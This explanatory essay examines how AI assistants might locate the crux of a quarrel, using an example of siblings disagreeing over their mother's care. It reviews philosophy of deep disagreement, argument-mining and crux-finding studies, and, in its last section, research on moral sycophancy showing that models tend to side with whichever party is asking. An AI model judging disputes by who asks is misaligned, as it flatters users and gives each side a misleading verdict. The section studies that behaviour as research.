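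Lugg's *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* (1986) was the first reply to Fogelin. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agreed with Fogelin, against Lugg, that some disagreements defy rational resolution, but suggested that these may concern a single proposition and not a whole system. If so, an assistant could name the crux of a deep disagreement even though nobody could settle it. A reply co-written by Wright separates Fogelin's modest claim, that argument can't resolve some disputes, from his more radical claim that they are beyond rational resolution. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, maintains that reason sometimes helps to resolve deep disagreements.

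Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that two people can also resolve a disagreement rationally by both suspending judgement, which may be the right response in Fogelin's examples. This is harder for people who have to act. Maya and Tom can suspend judgement about autonomy, but their mother still needs somewhere to sleep tonight. If they do nothing, she stays at home, which is what Maya wanted.

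Fogelin's discussion of quotas also supports naming the crux more than he seems to intend. He says that opponents of quotas assume only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that one social group can have a claim against another. He sees no way to decide between them, but he needs only two sentences to state the difference, and a reader who thought the two sides were arguing about statistics will understand the dispute better after reading them.

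He grants that deep disagreements needn't be common and that a disagreement can be heated without being deep. Maya and Tom's disagreement is probably heated but not deep. They would both listen to a doctor, and they both think their mother's safety and wishes matter. Their disagreement would be much deeper if Tom believed that an old woman's wishes don't matter once her eldest son has decided.

In *Bridging the Divide*, Willis (2026) makes a philosophical case for using language models in both deep disagreements and socially fraught ones, in which people avoid a subject because they might lose face or get hurt. In a socially fraught disagreement, someone can rehearse arguments and explore the opposing view with a model at little social risk. In a deep one, the model can point out that the two people are reasoning from different frameworks and help them notice their own assumptions. Fogelin's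 doubt still applies to deep disagreements, because learning that they have different frameworks doesn't give people a shared one. The proposal looks more promising for fraught disagreements, which are presumably more common in families. For example, Tom may never have dared to tell Maya that he is exhausted, and he could practice saying it to an assistant first.

### How onlookers judge a dispute

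The distinction between facts and values is useful in a quarrel only if people can recognise it. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, tested this with short invented scenes about managers at work. They compared what they call causal disagreements, about what causes what, with moral disagreements, about what is desirable. These are roughly disagreements about facts and about values.

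In their first study, 95 people in the United States read a conversation between two managers, Wilson and Smith, about opening a daycare centre for employees' children. In the causal version, Wilson says the centre might reduce absenteeism and Smith says it would expose the company to legal liability. In the moral version, Wilson says a company that calls itself a family should act like one, and Smith says it is unfair to spend company money on only some employees. The readers then rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how much the managers disagreed about consequences and about values.

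Readers of the causal version easily recognised the disagreement as causal, giving average ratings of 4.08 for causal disagreement and 2.15 for moral disagreement. Readers of the moral version were much less sure. They rated moral disagreement at 3.54 and causal disagreement at 3.26, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The two groups thought the managers equally likely to reach an agreement.

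The main study had 475 participants and two scenes, one about daycare and one about technology to cut carbon emissions. This time the text stated what each manager privately thought. In different versions, the managers disagreed about whether the project would work, whether the company had a moral duty to do such things, both, or neither. Other participants learned only that the managers had different views. The table shows how much worse participants' ratings were, on 5-point scales, than when the managers agreed about both matters.

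| What participants expected | Causal disagreement only | Moral disagreement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty reaching agreement | +0.58 | +0.87 | +1.68 |
| Tension between the managers | +1.12 | +1.42 | +1.97 |
| Avoiding each other in future | +0.78 | +1.13 | +1.81 |
| Anger, contempt and disgust | +0.62 | +0.91 | +1.45 |

In the main study by Koçak and colleagues, moral disagreement looked worse than causal disagreement on all four measures. For the daycare scene alone, however, the difference was not statistically reliable on three of them. An earlier version of the study, with 463 participants, found no overall difference, and there causal disagreement made agreement look harder to reach. The evidence that people regard value disputes as harder is therefore fairly weak. Disagreement of both kinds looked clearly worse than either alone, which is some reason for an assistant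 to tell people when they disagree about only one.

But the assistant can't assume users will take this in. In the daycare scene, even when participants were told outright that both managers believed in the moral duty and disagreed only about whether the centre would help parents, they rated the moral disagreement at 2.39, compared with 1.55 when the managers agreed about everything. Maya could likewise read "you differ about how likely she is to fall" and still think Tom doesn't care what their mother wants.

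In the earlier version, Koçak and colleagues also asked participants how the managers might resolve their differences. Research and statistical data were themes in the answers only for purely causal disagreements, and mediation was a theme for every kind except purely moral ones. People evidently connect factual disagreements with checking the facts, and they may see less point in outside help when the disagreement is only about values.

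Koçak and colleagues suggest that a mediator could present a conflict as mainly about causes, perhaps when its real source is unclear, so that people keep trying to resolve it. They concede that this may be controversial. An assistant should be wary of doing this, because the risk may not be a crux for Maya.

All these participants were judging fictional colleagues and had no stake in the disputes. They predicted how the disputes would go but never saw how any of them ended. People in a real quarrel may be worse at telling the two kinds of dispute apart. Researchers have since given the same scenes to language models, which also have no stake in the disputes.

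### Words like "cruel"

When Maya says "It would be cruel to move her," she is both describing what would happen to her mother and condemning it. Philosophers call words like "cruel" thick terms. Hilary Putnam used "cruel" to argue that people can't neatly separate descriptions from evaluations, because someone with no sense of what is bad about cruelty couldn't tell which acts the word covers. If he is right, an assistant that sorts Maya's sentence into a factual part and a value part has misunderstood it.

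Chalmers's method avoids much of this difficulty because it needs only another sentence that captures some part of the dispute, not a translation of the contested word. An assistant can ask whether Maya thinks their mother would still be miserable after three months, and whether she would call the move cruel if their mother settled in happily. Maya can answer both questions without defining cruelty. If she says the move would be cruel however happy their mother became, her objection doesn't depend on whether their mother would be miserable.

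The objection does show that assistants shouldn't label a whole quarrel "factual" or "moral". Tom may rate the risk as high partly because he dreads another phone call from the hospital, and Maya may rate it as low partly because she hates the thought of the home. A single quarrel can contain a prediction, a ranking of what matters and a disputed word, any of which could be the crux. When an assistant can't separate them, it should say so.

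### Whether naming a clash of values makes it worse

Yale denied Stevenson tenure, apparently because he had concluded that some moral disputes may be impossible to resolve rationally. Another philosopher, Brand Blanshard, warned that it would be "an international disaster" if the world came to accept theories like Stevenson's. People who believe they can still win an argument have a reason to keep talking, and an assistant that tells them they differ over values may take that reason away.

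Gallie saw this danger in his own theory. Someone who learns that a concept is essentially contested may come to respect the rival view as a useful source of criticism, and argue better as a result. Or they may give up on persuasion and decide "to damn the heretics". Gallie answered that people who turn to force this quickly were never very reasonable, and that the danger has no logical bearing on his analysis. That may be a fair defence of a philosophical theory, but an assistant has to consider what Maya will do after reading its reply.

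Some evidence supports the worry. Koçak and colleagues cite research in which people who saw their preferences as moral commitments were less tolerant of those who disagreed and avoided dealing with them. Maya may have thought of the move as a practical problem until an assistant told her that she and her brother have different values.

But Maya and Tom already have worse explanations for each other's behaviour. Maya thinks Tom sees their mother as a burden, and Tom thinks Maya is pretending the falls don't matter. "You both want her to be safe and to have a say, and you give more weight to her say than he does" is milder than either, and if it is also accurate, it may well calm them down. An accurate account won't always be mild, though. If Tom wants to sell the house and is hiding this behind talk of safety, naming the crux could do lasting damage, and an assistant that has heard only from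 Maya would be guessing. It would do better to suggest a question for her to ask him, such as whether he would still want their mother to move if the therapist found the house safe.

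## How well machines find the premise two people dispute

An assistant has to find a crux before it can name one, often in a few angry messages. Researchers were working on part of this task before chatbots existed, in a field called argument mining. They build programs that extract claims, premises and the links between them from text.

### Mapping two sentences

Suppose Tom writes, "Mum should move into a home, because she fell twice last winter." Maya replies, "She's told us she wants to stay, so moving her would be a betrayal."

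A program first cuts the sentences into units and labels each one as a claim or a premise. Tom claims that their mother should move, and his premise is that she fell twice. Maya claims that moving her would be a betrayal, and her premise is that their mother wants to stay. Words such as "because" and "so" help the program tell claims from premises, though angry people often leave them out.

The program then marks each premise as supporting the claim in the same sentence, and Maya's claim as attacking Tom's. Maya doesn't deny the falls and Tom doesn't deny the wish, so nothing attacks either premise, which is how arguing past each other appears on an argument map.

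In the last step, the program supplies the premises Maya and Tom left out, because the ones they stated aren't enough to support their claims. Tom needs something like "a danger this serious outweighs her wish", and Maya needs something like "her wish should decide even if she may be badly hurt". These added premises contradict each other, so the program has found a possible crux that neither of them wrote down. But Maya's argument works just as well with a different addition, "the house is safe enough for her wish to decide", and in that case she and Tom may disagree about the house. Her sentence doesn't show which premise she has in mind.

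Early programs learned the first two steps from hand-labelled texts, such as persuasive essays. Researchers at the University of Dundee also labelled episodes of *The Moral Maze*, a BBC radio programme in which panellists cross-examine witnesses about a moral question. The third step was harder. In 2018, Ivan Habernal and colleagues published a test in which a program read a reason and a claim, then chose which of two opposing unstated premises made the reason support the claim. BERT, a language model from Google, soon scored 77%, close to the score of untrained people. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao then showed that BERT was relying on giveaway words such as "not". When they balanced these words across the right and wrong answers, BERT did no better than chance.

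Today's models can write the missing premise, but human readers don't always agree on what it should be. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) deals with arguments that rest on personal values. One reader might connect an argument for a multi-party system with universalism, because such a system can give everyone equal opportunities, while another sees a different value behind it. The researchers trained programs to spot arguments that would divide readers this way. Predicting the division directly worked much better than predicting the values and inferring the division from them. An assistant could use such predictions to decide when to ask users what they meant.

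### Which disagreements depend on others

Newer systems also try to classify the disagreements they find. *TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts claims, premises and unstated assumptions from an argument, then uses a language model to predict how people with different worldviews would judge it. The program sorts their differences into conflicts of value, different definitions, different assumptions, and shared values that the two sides rank differently. The last category might suit Maya and Tom. But the program takes its sides from six ready-made political profiles, such as libertarian and communist, and neither Maya nor Tom is arguing from a political theory. In an evaluation with 52 participants, the average rating for claim extraction was 6.67 out of 10. Stieger and colleagues did not test whether the program explains disagreements correctly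 and left that to future work.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied disagreements about the risks of AI in nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and premises from a summary, and a third compared their results and produced the final version. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations (judgements about what is good or bad).

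Of the 1,943 conclusions kept, 76% depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated. The models classed 42.5% of evaluations and 39.7% of definitions as unstated, compared with about 9% of current facts and 5% of forecasts. People evidently tend to leave out premises they think are obvious, and in a moral quarrel these may well be the premises in dispute.

To compare two speakers, the models first check whether their conclusions conflict, meaning that one person couldn't hold both. Maya's and Tom's sentences might not conflict, because someone could think that moving their mother would be a betrayal and also that she should move. In the podcast debate about whether AI threatens human existence, 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions conflicted. In the debate about AI and human relationships, only 26% did, and most pairs sounded opposed without contradicting each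 other.

The models then look for incompatible claims about the same thing and sort them into root and derivative disagreements. A derivative disagreement would disappear if the speakers settled another one, while a root disagreement doesn't depend on any other. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the risks of AI are manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks people can't control a superintelligent system forever. The models found seven disagreements between the two men, three of them roots. All four derivative disagreements depended on one root, which was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

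An assistant that can find the disputed premise would be useful in a family quarrel. Maya and Tom might argue about the stairs, the bathroom and whether someone should sleep in the house, when all three depend on how likely their mother is to fall. The assistant could suggest they discuss that first.

A root disagreement isn't necessarily a crux, however. Settling it would settle other disagreements, but might not change anyone's conclusion. In the earlier numerical example, one version of Maya disagreed with Tom about the risk but would have opposed the move even at his figure. For her, the risk could be a root disagreement without being a crux. An assistant that uses the root test also has to check whether settling the disagreement would change either person's conclusion.

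Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast guests rarely disagreed about current facts. In the debate about existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of root disagreements, forecasts 26%, and evaluations 11%. Forecasts made up 48% of root disagreements about jobs. In the debate about relationships, evaluations made up about a third of the disagreements. For instance, one guest cited measured reductions in loneliness among people who talk to AI companions. Another didn't dispute the measurements but thought real human contact was preferable.

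Two doctoral students checked the extraction on 30 of the summaries, extracting the arguments themselves before reading the models' versions. Both accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation and found no invented content. This is good evidence that models can summarise an argument faithfully, but weaker evidence that they can tell where two people disagree, because the students did not check the comparisons between speakers. The speakers took no part either, so LeCun and Yampolskiy never said whether the three roots were right. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that people in a real exchange may clear up some disagreements and discover others.

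### When a model sees a factual dispute

Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2024), in *LLMs as mediators*, compared models with people more directly by giving OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the conversation between two managers about a workplace daycare centre that human readers had already judged. Both models could distinguish the concepts of causal and moral disagreement. But when the managers disagreed about values, the models rated their disagreement about causes higher, and their disagreement about values lower, than people did.

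The people were a weak standard for comparison, since they had barely recognised the value dispute themselves. GPT-4's error was especially large when the rating questions used concrete language about the issue, which is how an assistant would normally talk to Maya.

If an assistant made this mistake with Maya and Tom, it might send them to an occupational therapist even though they already agreed about the danger. The suggestion would look helpful, and the visit might be worthwhile, but they would still disagree afterward. Both models are old, and newer ones may not make the same mistake.

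The error is still a reason for some caution about the podcast results. A model that leans towards causal explanations would find more causal disagreements and fewer moral ones, which is roughly the pattern in the newer models' results on existential risk and jobs. Koçak and colleagues consider a related objection, that an analysis of text will miss values because speakers leave them unstated. They reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that the forecasters who spent weeks arguing about AI risk also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The method also found plenty of value disagreement in the debate about relationships, so it can detect such disagreement, though it could still underestimate it.

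### Writing questions instead of listing disagreements

The best test of newer models concerns disagreements that people haven't noticed they have. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some code. The engineer agrees and spends the week preparing to work with PyTorch, but the lead meant an older tool called Lua-Torch. Nothing in their conversation would make a listener suspect a misunderstanding.

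A model could read the conversation and list the hidden disagreements. Liu and colleagues compared this with having the model write multiple-choice questions that each person answers separately. If the lead and the engineer choose different answers to "Which version of Torch did you have in mind?", they have shown that they disagree without a model having to judge whether they do.

To score the two methods against known answers, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 300 test conversations between pairs of invented colleagues and plant a few disagreements in each. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, was given each colleague's private goals and assumptions and answered the questions in their roles. GPT-5.4 then threw out questions that were badly worded, repeated an earlier question, or concerned something the colleagues had openly debated.

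The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of a model's answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the real disagreements that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose Maya and Tom disagree about four things, and an assistant lists five, two of them correctly. Its precision is 40%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 44%. An assistant that listed only one disagreement and got it right would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 40%. A more complete list can therefore get a higher F1, although one correct answer may be all Maya and Tom need.

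The table shows the F1 scores of three models. The last column gives their scores when they also saw the colleagues' private goals, assumptions and thoughts while writing their questions.

| Model | Listing disagreements | Writing questions | Writing questions with private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2% | 49.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 43.0% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 28.0% | 76.4% |

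All nine models that Liu and colleagues tested did better when they wrote questions than when they listed disagreements, by an average of 13.5 points. GPT-5.4's precision was only about 30% for listed disagreements and about 45% for questions, so more than half of its questions still failed. But a failed question does less harm than a false statement. If an assistant wrongly tells Maya that Tom cares more about the house than about their mother, she may believe it. If it instead asks them both a question and they give the same answer, they learn that they agree and lose only a minute.

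The last column matters most for a quarrel. With the private information, the small model Qwen3-8B easily beat every larger model that lacked it. The larger models' main problem was missing information, and better reasoning could only partly make up for that. Maya's messages may likewise not contain what Tom is assuming, however capable an assistant becomes.

A good question also needs answer options that separate the two people's interpretations. In one test conversation, a product manager and a data scientist agree to check a change against "the last two weeks" of cases. One means the last two calendar weeks by processing date, and the other means the latest complete two weeks by transaction date. GPT-5.4 wrote twelve questions about the conversation, but none counted as uncovering any of the four planted disagreements. On six of them, the two colleagues chose the same answer. GPT-5.4 often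 offered generic meanings of a phrase, so both people's interpretations fitted the same option. A model that asked Maya and Tom whether "good care" means "meeting her needs" would have the same problem.

### Eighteen real meetings

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to write better questions. The trained version scored 51.8%, which was not reliably different from GPT-5.4's score. They then tried it on 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. The meetings lasted 9 to 90 minutes and were mostly about research and software. Afterwards, participants separately answered three sets of questions, each written by a different model, without knowing which model had written which set. Where their answers differed, they marked whether the question had revealed a real disagreement that the meeting hadn't resolved.

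The trained model's questions revealed an average of 2.89 such disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the original Qwen3-8B. These figures count a disagreement if at least one participant considered it real. When all participants had to consider it real, the averages fell to 1.22, 0.61 and 0.72, respectively. The looser count is defensible because a person may be the only one who realises that they understood something differently. But this also means that people can disagree about whether they disagree, so an assistant shouldn't treat two different answers as settling whether they do.

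Roughly 32% of the disagreements in the real meetings were about what would count as achieving a shared goal, and 21% were about how to do something. Another 18% were about what a word or phrase meant, and 16% were about what a task included. In most of the rest, one person took for granted something another didn't know, or people had different examples in mind.

Some of these apply to Maya and Tom, who both want good care for their mother but have different standards for it. They might also mean different things by "moving", if Tom is thinking of a month's trial and Maya of selling the house. But the classification has no category for people who agree about the facts and weigh what matters differently. When building the test conversations, Liu and colleagues told the model to avoid disagreements that were only about priorities. Maya and Tom may have this kind of disagreement, so the 49.5%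 can't be taken as an estimate of how often an assistant would find their crux.

The researchers also tested whether finding a disagreement helps teams of AI agents solve problems. In one set of problems, each agent had information that the others lacked. Teams of Qwen3-8B agents got 24.6% of the problems right after an ordinary discussion and 26.2% after each agent had looked for disagreements by itself. They got 35.4% right when the trained model asked them questions and they discussed the ones they had answered differently. This also took far fewer extra rounds of discussion than having the agents look for disagreements themselves. Pointing to a specific disagreement evidently helped more than telling the agents to talk again. But these problems had correct answers and involved no anger, so the result may not apply to arguments between people.

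### Guessing the crux in advance

Results from Reber and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably work out the crux from the topic alone, even when they are predicting their own disagreements. This is a reason for an assistant not to rely on the topic alone in an argument about care homes, although it has read many such arguments.

A small version of GPT-5.4 forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times, using scouting reports on the teams. A model then compared the forecasts in pairs and extracted the questions on which they differed. Separately, a model read all the scouting reports and predicted what those questions would be. For one game, it predicted that the forecasts would differ over whether free throws became decisive. One thing they actually differed on was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

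The researchers grouped questions that had the same meaning and measured the share of groups that contained both predicted and actual cruxes. The average was 13.4%, and it rose to 39.2% when they randomly shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels. On 15 questions about world events, the figures were 39.9% before shuffling and 70.9% after.

The shuffle shows how much the predicted and actual cruxes would overlap if the two sets were mixed together, so a result below that level means that they were about different things. It doesn't mean that random guesses would have been better than the model's predictions, because the shuffle doesn't test random guesses. Asking the model to be more specific narrowed the gap by about a third.

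Reading one finished forecast worked better than predicting in advance. For the basketball games, it gave an overlap of 18.8%, compared with 25.1% for the shuffle. But one forecast still revealed only 28.6% of the cruxes that emerged from comparing all nine. Hearing only from Maya is a little like reading one forecast. Her account may contain real clues to the crux, but an assistant can see much more by comparing it with Tom's.

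The comparison is limited because Reber and colleagues used mostly small models and counted every crux equally, however much it would have changed a forecast. For the world events, the predicting model also didn't have the web pages that the forecasts drew on. And one model's nine forecasts differ for different reasons than a brother and sister's opinions do. Still, the study shows that a list of sensible considerations may have little to do with what divides two particular arguments.

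*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify facts worth finding out. Eight models were given 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, with up to ten news articles about each. For each question, the model had to write a yes-or-no question whose answer would become known within a 30-day window and would shift people's expectations about the original question. In this benchmark, "crux" means a useful piece of information, whether or not two people disagree about it.

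The betting price served as the measure of expectations. If the price implied a probability p in the 24 hours before the model's question was settled, and p′ in the 24 hours after, the model's score was

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

The score is zero if the price doesn't move and increases with the size of the move. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016, equivalent to a move from 50% to about 57%. Picking a moment at random averaged 0.007, equivalent to a move from 50% to 55%. Picking the best moment with hindsight averaged 0.129, equivalent to a move from 50% to 71%, though nobody could have foreseen all of those moments. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing, but the other five models didn't reliably do so.

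The exact wording of a question made a large difference to its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, the original question was whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 when they arrested two people. DeepSeek V3.1's question was whether they would arrest and charge someone. It scored only 0.002 because the charges came four days later, when bettors had already reacted to the arrests. Similarly, "Is the house safe?" and "How likely is she to have a serious fall in the next year?" sound like the same question, but only the second gives an occupational therapist something definite to estimate.

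The models' scores correlated strongly with their general ability (0.90), so newer models will probably do better at this task, which is encouraging for factual cruxes. The correlation is little evidence about value cruxes, because no event will settle how much a mother's wish should count and thereby move a price.

### What carries over to a family quarrel

These tests used podcast interviews, work meetings, forecasts and an invented conversation about a daycare centre. None asked a model to name the crux of a real moral quarrel between two people and then checked whether changing their minds about it would have changed their conclusions. The evidence about moral quarrels is therefore indirect.

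In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), language models identified the point of contention in simulated mediations of legal cases, such as disputes over housing contracts. One of the best, DeepSeek V3, scored 0.54 on a measure of how much of its wording matched a reference answer in the same order. That score doesn't show how often the model found the right crux, because "her wish should decide" and "her wish should not decide" are nearly identical by that measure, while a correct answer in different words could score poorly. A legal claim also has a more definite form than a complaint about a brother, so the result may not carry over to everyday arguments.

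Models can also miss the moment when a conversation turns into a conflict. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tested whether they could tell when a dispute between people from different cultures needed a mediator. The models tended to choose a point by its position in the conversation and largely ignored what people were saying. In the researchers' analysis, accuracy fell to chance (about one in six) or below. This problem doesn't arise with Maya, who asks for help, but an assistant in a group chat would have to decide when to speak.

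Some of the findings should still apply to Maya and Tom. People leave their values and definitions unstated in families as well as on podcasts, and an assistant lacks private information in both settings. It may lack more in a family, where a remark about a care home can refer to something that happened twenty years ago. Strong emotion could also make the disputed premise harder to find, because people may leave out their real reason or not know it.

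In another respect, a quarrel may be easier for a model than a work meeting. The colleagues thought they agreed, so the model had to find a problem that nobody suspected. Maya and Tom know they disagree, and they have been telling each other why. They may also agree on some things without knowing it. If they both answer that they would keep their mother at home as long as she was safe there, each learns that the other agrees.

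### Asking a separating question

An assistant should therefore ask about a suspected premise before saying that it divides two people. It can ask a separating question, which Maya and Tom would answer differently if the premise really divided them. The multiple-choice method shows whether their answers differ, but not whether the difference is a crux. To find that out, the assistant also has to ask what each would decide if the premise were true and if it were false.

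For the danger of the house, it could ask them both:

- How likely do you think Mum is to have a serious fall at home in the next year?
- Suppose an occupational therapist said the chance was one in two. Should she move or stay?
- Suppose the therapist said it was one in ten. Should she move or stay?

Applying the earlier numerical example, Tom and the three versions of Maya would answer as follows.

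| | Own estimate | If one in two | If one in ten | What the comparison with Tom shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | One in two | Move | Stay | |
| Maya, risk 0.1, weight 15 | One in ten | Move | Stay | The risk is a double crux |
| Maya, risk 0.1, weight 30 | One in ten | Stay | Stay | Tom would change his mind on the risk alone, but Maya wouldn't |
| Maya, risk 0.5, weight 30 | One in two | Stay | Stay | They agree about the risk and differ over her wish |

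The answers show which of the three Mayas is typing. If it is the first, the assistant can say, "You would agree on what to do if you agreed on the risk. You disagree about how high the risk is, so an assessment of the house could help." If it is the third, an assessment probably won't settle anything, and the assistant can say that they disagree about how much their mother's wish should count.

Two scenarios can still miss a case in between, where the same risk is high enough for Tom but not for the first Maya. The assistant could add a scenario there or ask each of them how high the risk would have to be. Many people would find that question difficult, though, and may have no exact number in mind.

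If the suspected crux is about values, the question should still describe a decision. Maya and Tom could easily both answer "very" to "How important is independence to you?" A better question is "If Mum understood the danger and still chose to stay, should that settle it?" Maya might say yes and Tom no. Or Tom might say, "Yes, but she doesn't understand it." In that case their crux may be whether their mother grasps the risk. Neither had mentioned this, and a conversation with her doctor could help clear it up.

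The assistant should let people give their own answer as well as choose from a list. A list makes answers easy to compare, but the assistant wrote it and may have left out Tom's real concern. If he answers that he would agree to anything that let him sleep through the night, his sister has a practical problem to solve.

In a shared chat, Maya and Tom should answer before they see each other's replies, as the meeting participants did. Otherwise, whoever answers second may respond to the first person instead of the question. Two or three questions are probably enough, because upset people won't want to fill in a questionnaire. The assistant should then describe the crux as its best reading of their answers and ask whether they recognise it. Maya and Tom may be wrong about what would change their minds, and none of these studies tested this combination of questions in a family quarrel.

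When Maya is alone with the assistant, it can ask what she would want if the risk were as high as Tom thinks. Her answer will show whether the risk is a crux for her. The assistant can't answer for Tom, but it can give Maya the same question to ask him, worded so that it doesn't suggest the answer she expects, and explain what each reply would mean.

Liu and colleagues designed their method for groups in which everyone has consented and can see the questions and results. They advise against letting one party analyse a conversation without the others' knowledge, and note that a model's ideas about someone's private aims are guesses. If Maya pastes in a week of Tom's messages and asks what he is really after, she is asking for much the kind of analysis they advise against. The assistant can point out what Tom wrote and what he left unsaid, but should leave him to explain why.

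## Why verdicts lean toward the person who asks

An assistant could work out what divides Maya and Tom and still side with Maya because she is the one typing. Early research on sycophancy mostly dealt with facts, such as when a model agrees with a user who says that Nice is the capital of France. Anyone can find that mistake with an atlas. But if Maya asks whether Tom is being heartless, nobody can look up the answer, and a reply that agrees with her may even be right.

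Moral sycophancy means affirming whichever side of a moral conflict the user is on. An assistant that tells Maya she is right in a quarrel with Tom may have judged it well, but if it would have told Tom that he was right had he asked instead, its answer depended on who was asking. To detect this, researchers have to compare the replies each person would get rather than rely on a single reply.

How a model handles facts is a poor guide to how it handles a dispute. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models for moral sycophancy and related behaviors, and found high rates in GPT-4o and the lowest in Gemini. An earlier comparison of models' agreement with explicit claims had ranked the two in the opposite order.

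### Clearing both people

Cheng and colleagues used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other members reply with labels such as "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole". The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. They then showed a model each version separately and told it to answer with one of those two labels. A model that judges consistently should clear one person and blame the other.

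The score is the share of pairs in which the model clears both:

S = (1/N) Σ aᵢbᵢ

N is the number of pairs. For pair i, aᵢ is 1 if the model clears the original author and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is defined the same way for the person in the rewritten version. The product aᵢbᵢ is 1 only when the model clears both people.

In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who has told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say this and to call her daughter young and stupid. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o cleared both.

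On average, the eleven models judged neither person to be at fault in 48% of pairs. The researchers also let the models answer the same posts freely and checked whether each reply accepted the user's framing, meaning it took the user's description of the problem for granted. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Cleared both people | Accepted both people's framing |
|---|---|---|
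| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 80% |
| Average of all eleven | 48% | 76% |

The 48% is open to objection because GPT-4o wrote the second accounts and nobody involved in the quarrels checked them. GPT-4o may have made the wrongdoer more sympathetic by inventing a motive or dropping the worst detail, in which case the model was judging two different stories. The mother's version above kept her insult, so GPT-4o didn't always drop the worst detail.

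Even a perfect rewrite gives only one side, so someone who read only Maya's message could reasonably say that she had done nothing wrong, and someone who read only Tom's could say the same about him. The forum has a label for quarrels in which nobody is at fault, but the test didn't allow it. However, the researchers picked quarrels in which the forum clearly sided with one person, so blameless pairs like Maya and Tom should be less common among them.

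A model could also score badly just by being lenient. If it cleared 69% of all posters at random, it would clear both people in about 48% of pairs (0.69 × 0.69). Maya and Tom would get the same unhelpful answers whether the model was lenient with everyone or sycophantic, meaning that it favored whoever it was talking to.

### Swapping only the labels

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, avoided these problems by always showing the model both accounts in full. They put together 60 disputes about things like an overhanging tree, a flatmate's washing-up, an inheritance and the custody of a child. They told each dispute from both parties' points of view, using the same facts. In the prompt, they labelled one account "my side of the story" and the other "their side of the story", then asked whether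 the model would side with "me" or "them", allowing only "You" or "Them" as an answer.

Each dispute appeared four times, because either party could be the user and either account could come first, for a total of 240 prompts. Only the labels and the order changed within a dispute, and the researchers averaged over the order. A model that decided on the merits would support the same party whether or not that party was labeled the user. The model had to choose between the two people, so it couldn't be lenient to both.

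The answers were measured in logits, the scores that a language model gives every possible next word and then converts into probabilities. The gap between two words' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. A gap of 0 means the words are equally likely, a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

Presenting one party as the user raised GPT-4.1's support for that party by an average of 9.34 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the increase was 16.10 logits, which multiplies the odds by nearly 10 million.

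How much these numbers matter depends on the strength of the case. Suppose Maya and Tom each submit both accounts to a model with GPT-4.1's average shift, split evenly between favouring Tom when he asks and favouring Maya when she asks. The table shows the chance that the model sides with Tom.

| Tom's case on the merits | No labels | If Tom asks | If Maya asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced (0 logits) | 50% | 99% | 1% |
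| Somewhat stronger (2 logits) | 88% | 99.9% | 6% |
| Much stronger (8 logits) | 99.97% | Over 99.99% | 97% |

In the last row, the model's verdict favors Tom whoever asks, although the shift is as large as in the other rows. So an average shift in logits doesn't show how many verdicts changed. But it does mean that in a close dispute, probably the kind people most want help with, the labels could easily determine the verdict.

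The average also hides differences between disputes. Qwen2.5-7B leaned toward the user in all 60, but GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority. As Christian and Mazor point out, a bias against one user doesn't cancel a bias toward another, because each gets a bad answer. Both models are also fairly old and had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. The result is strong evidence that the word "my" can tilt a judgement, but we can't infer much from it about how far the word tilts a long reply from a current model.

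### Where the lean comes from

One suspected cause is training on raters' choices between pairs of replies. Cheng and colleagues checked this on 1,445 requests for advice in existing datasets of such choices. Of the replies raters preferred, 38% validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of those they rejected. Preferred replies were also more often indirect (58% versus 54%). The difference in how often replies accepted the user's framing was too small to be reliable.

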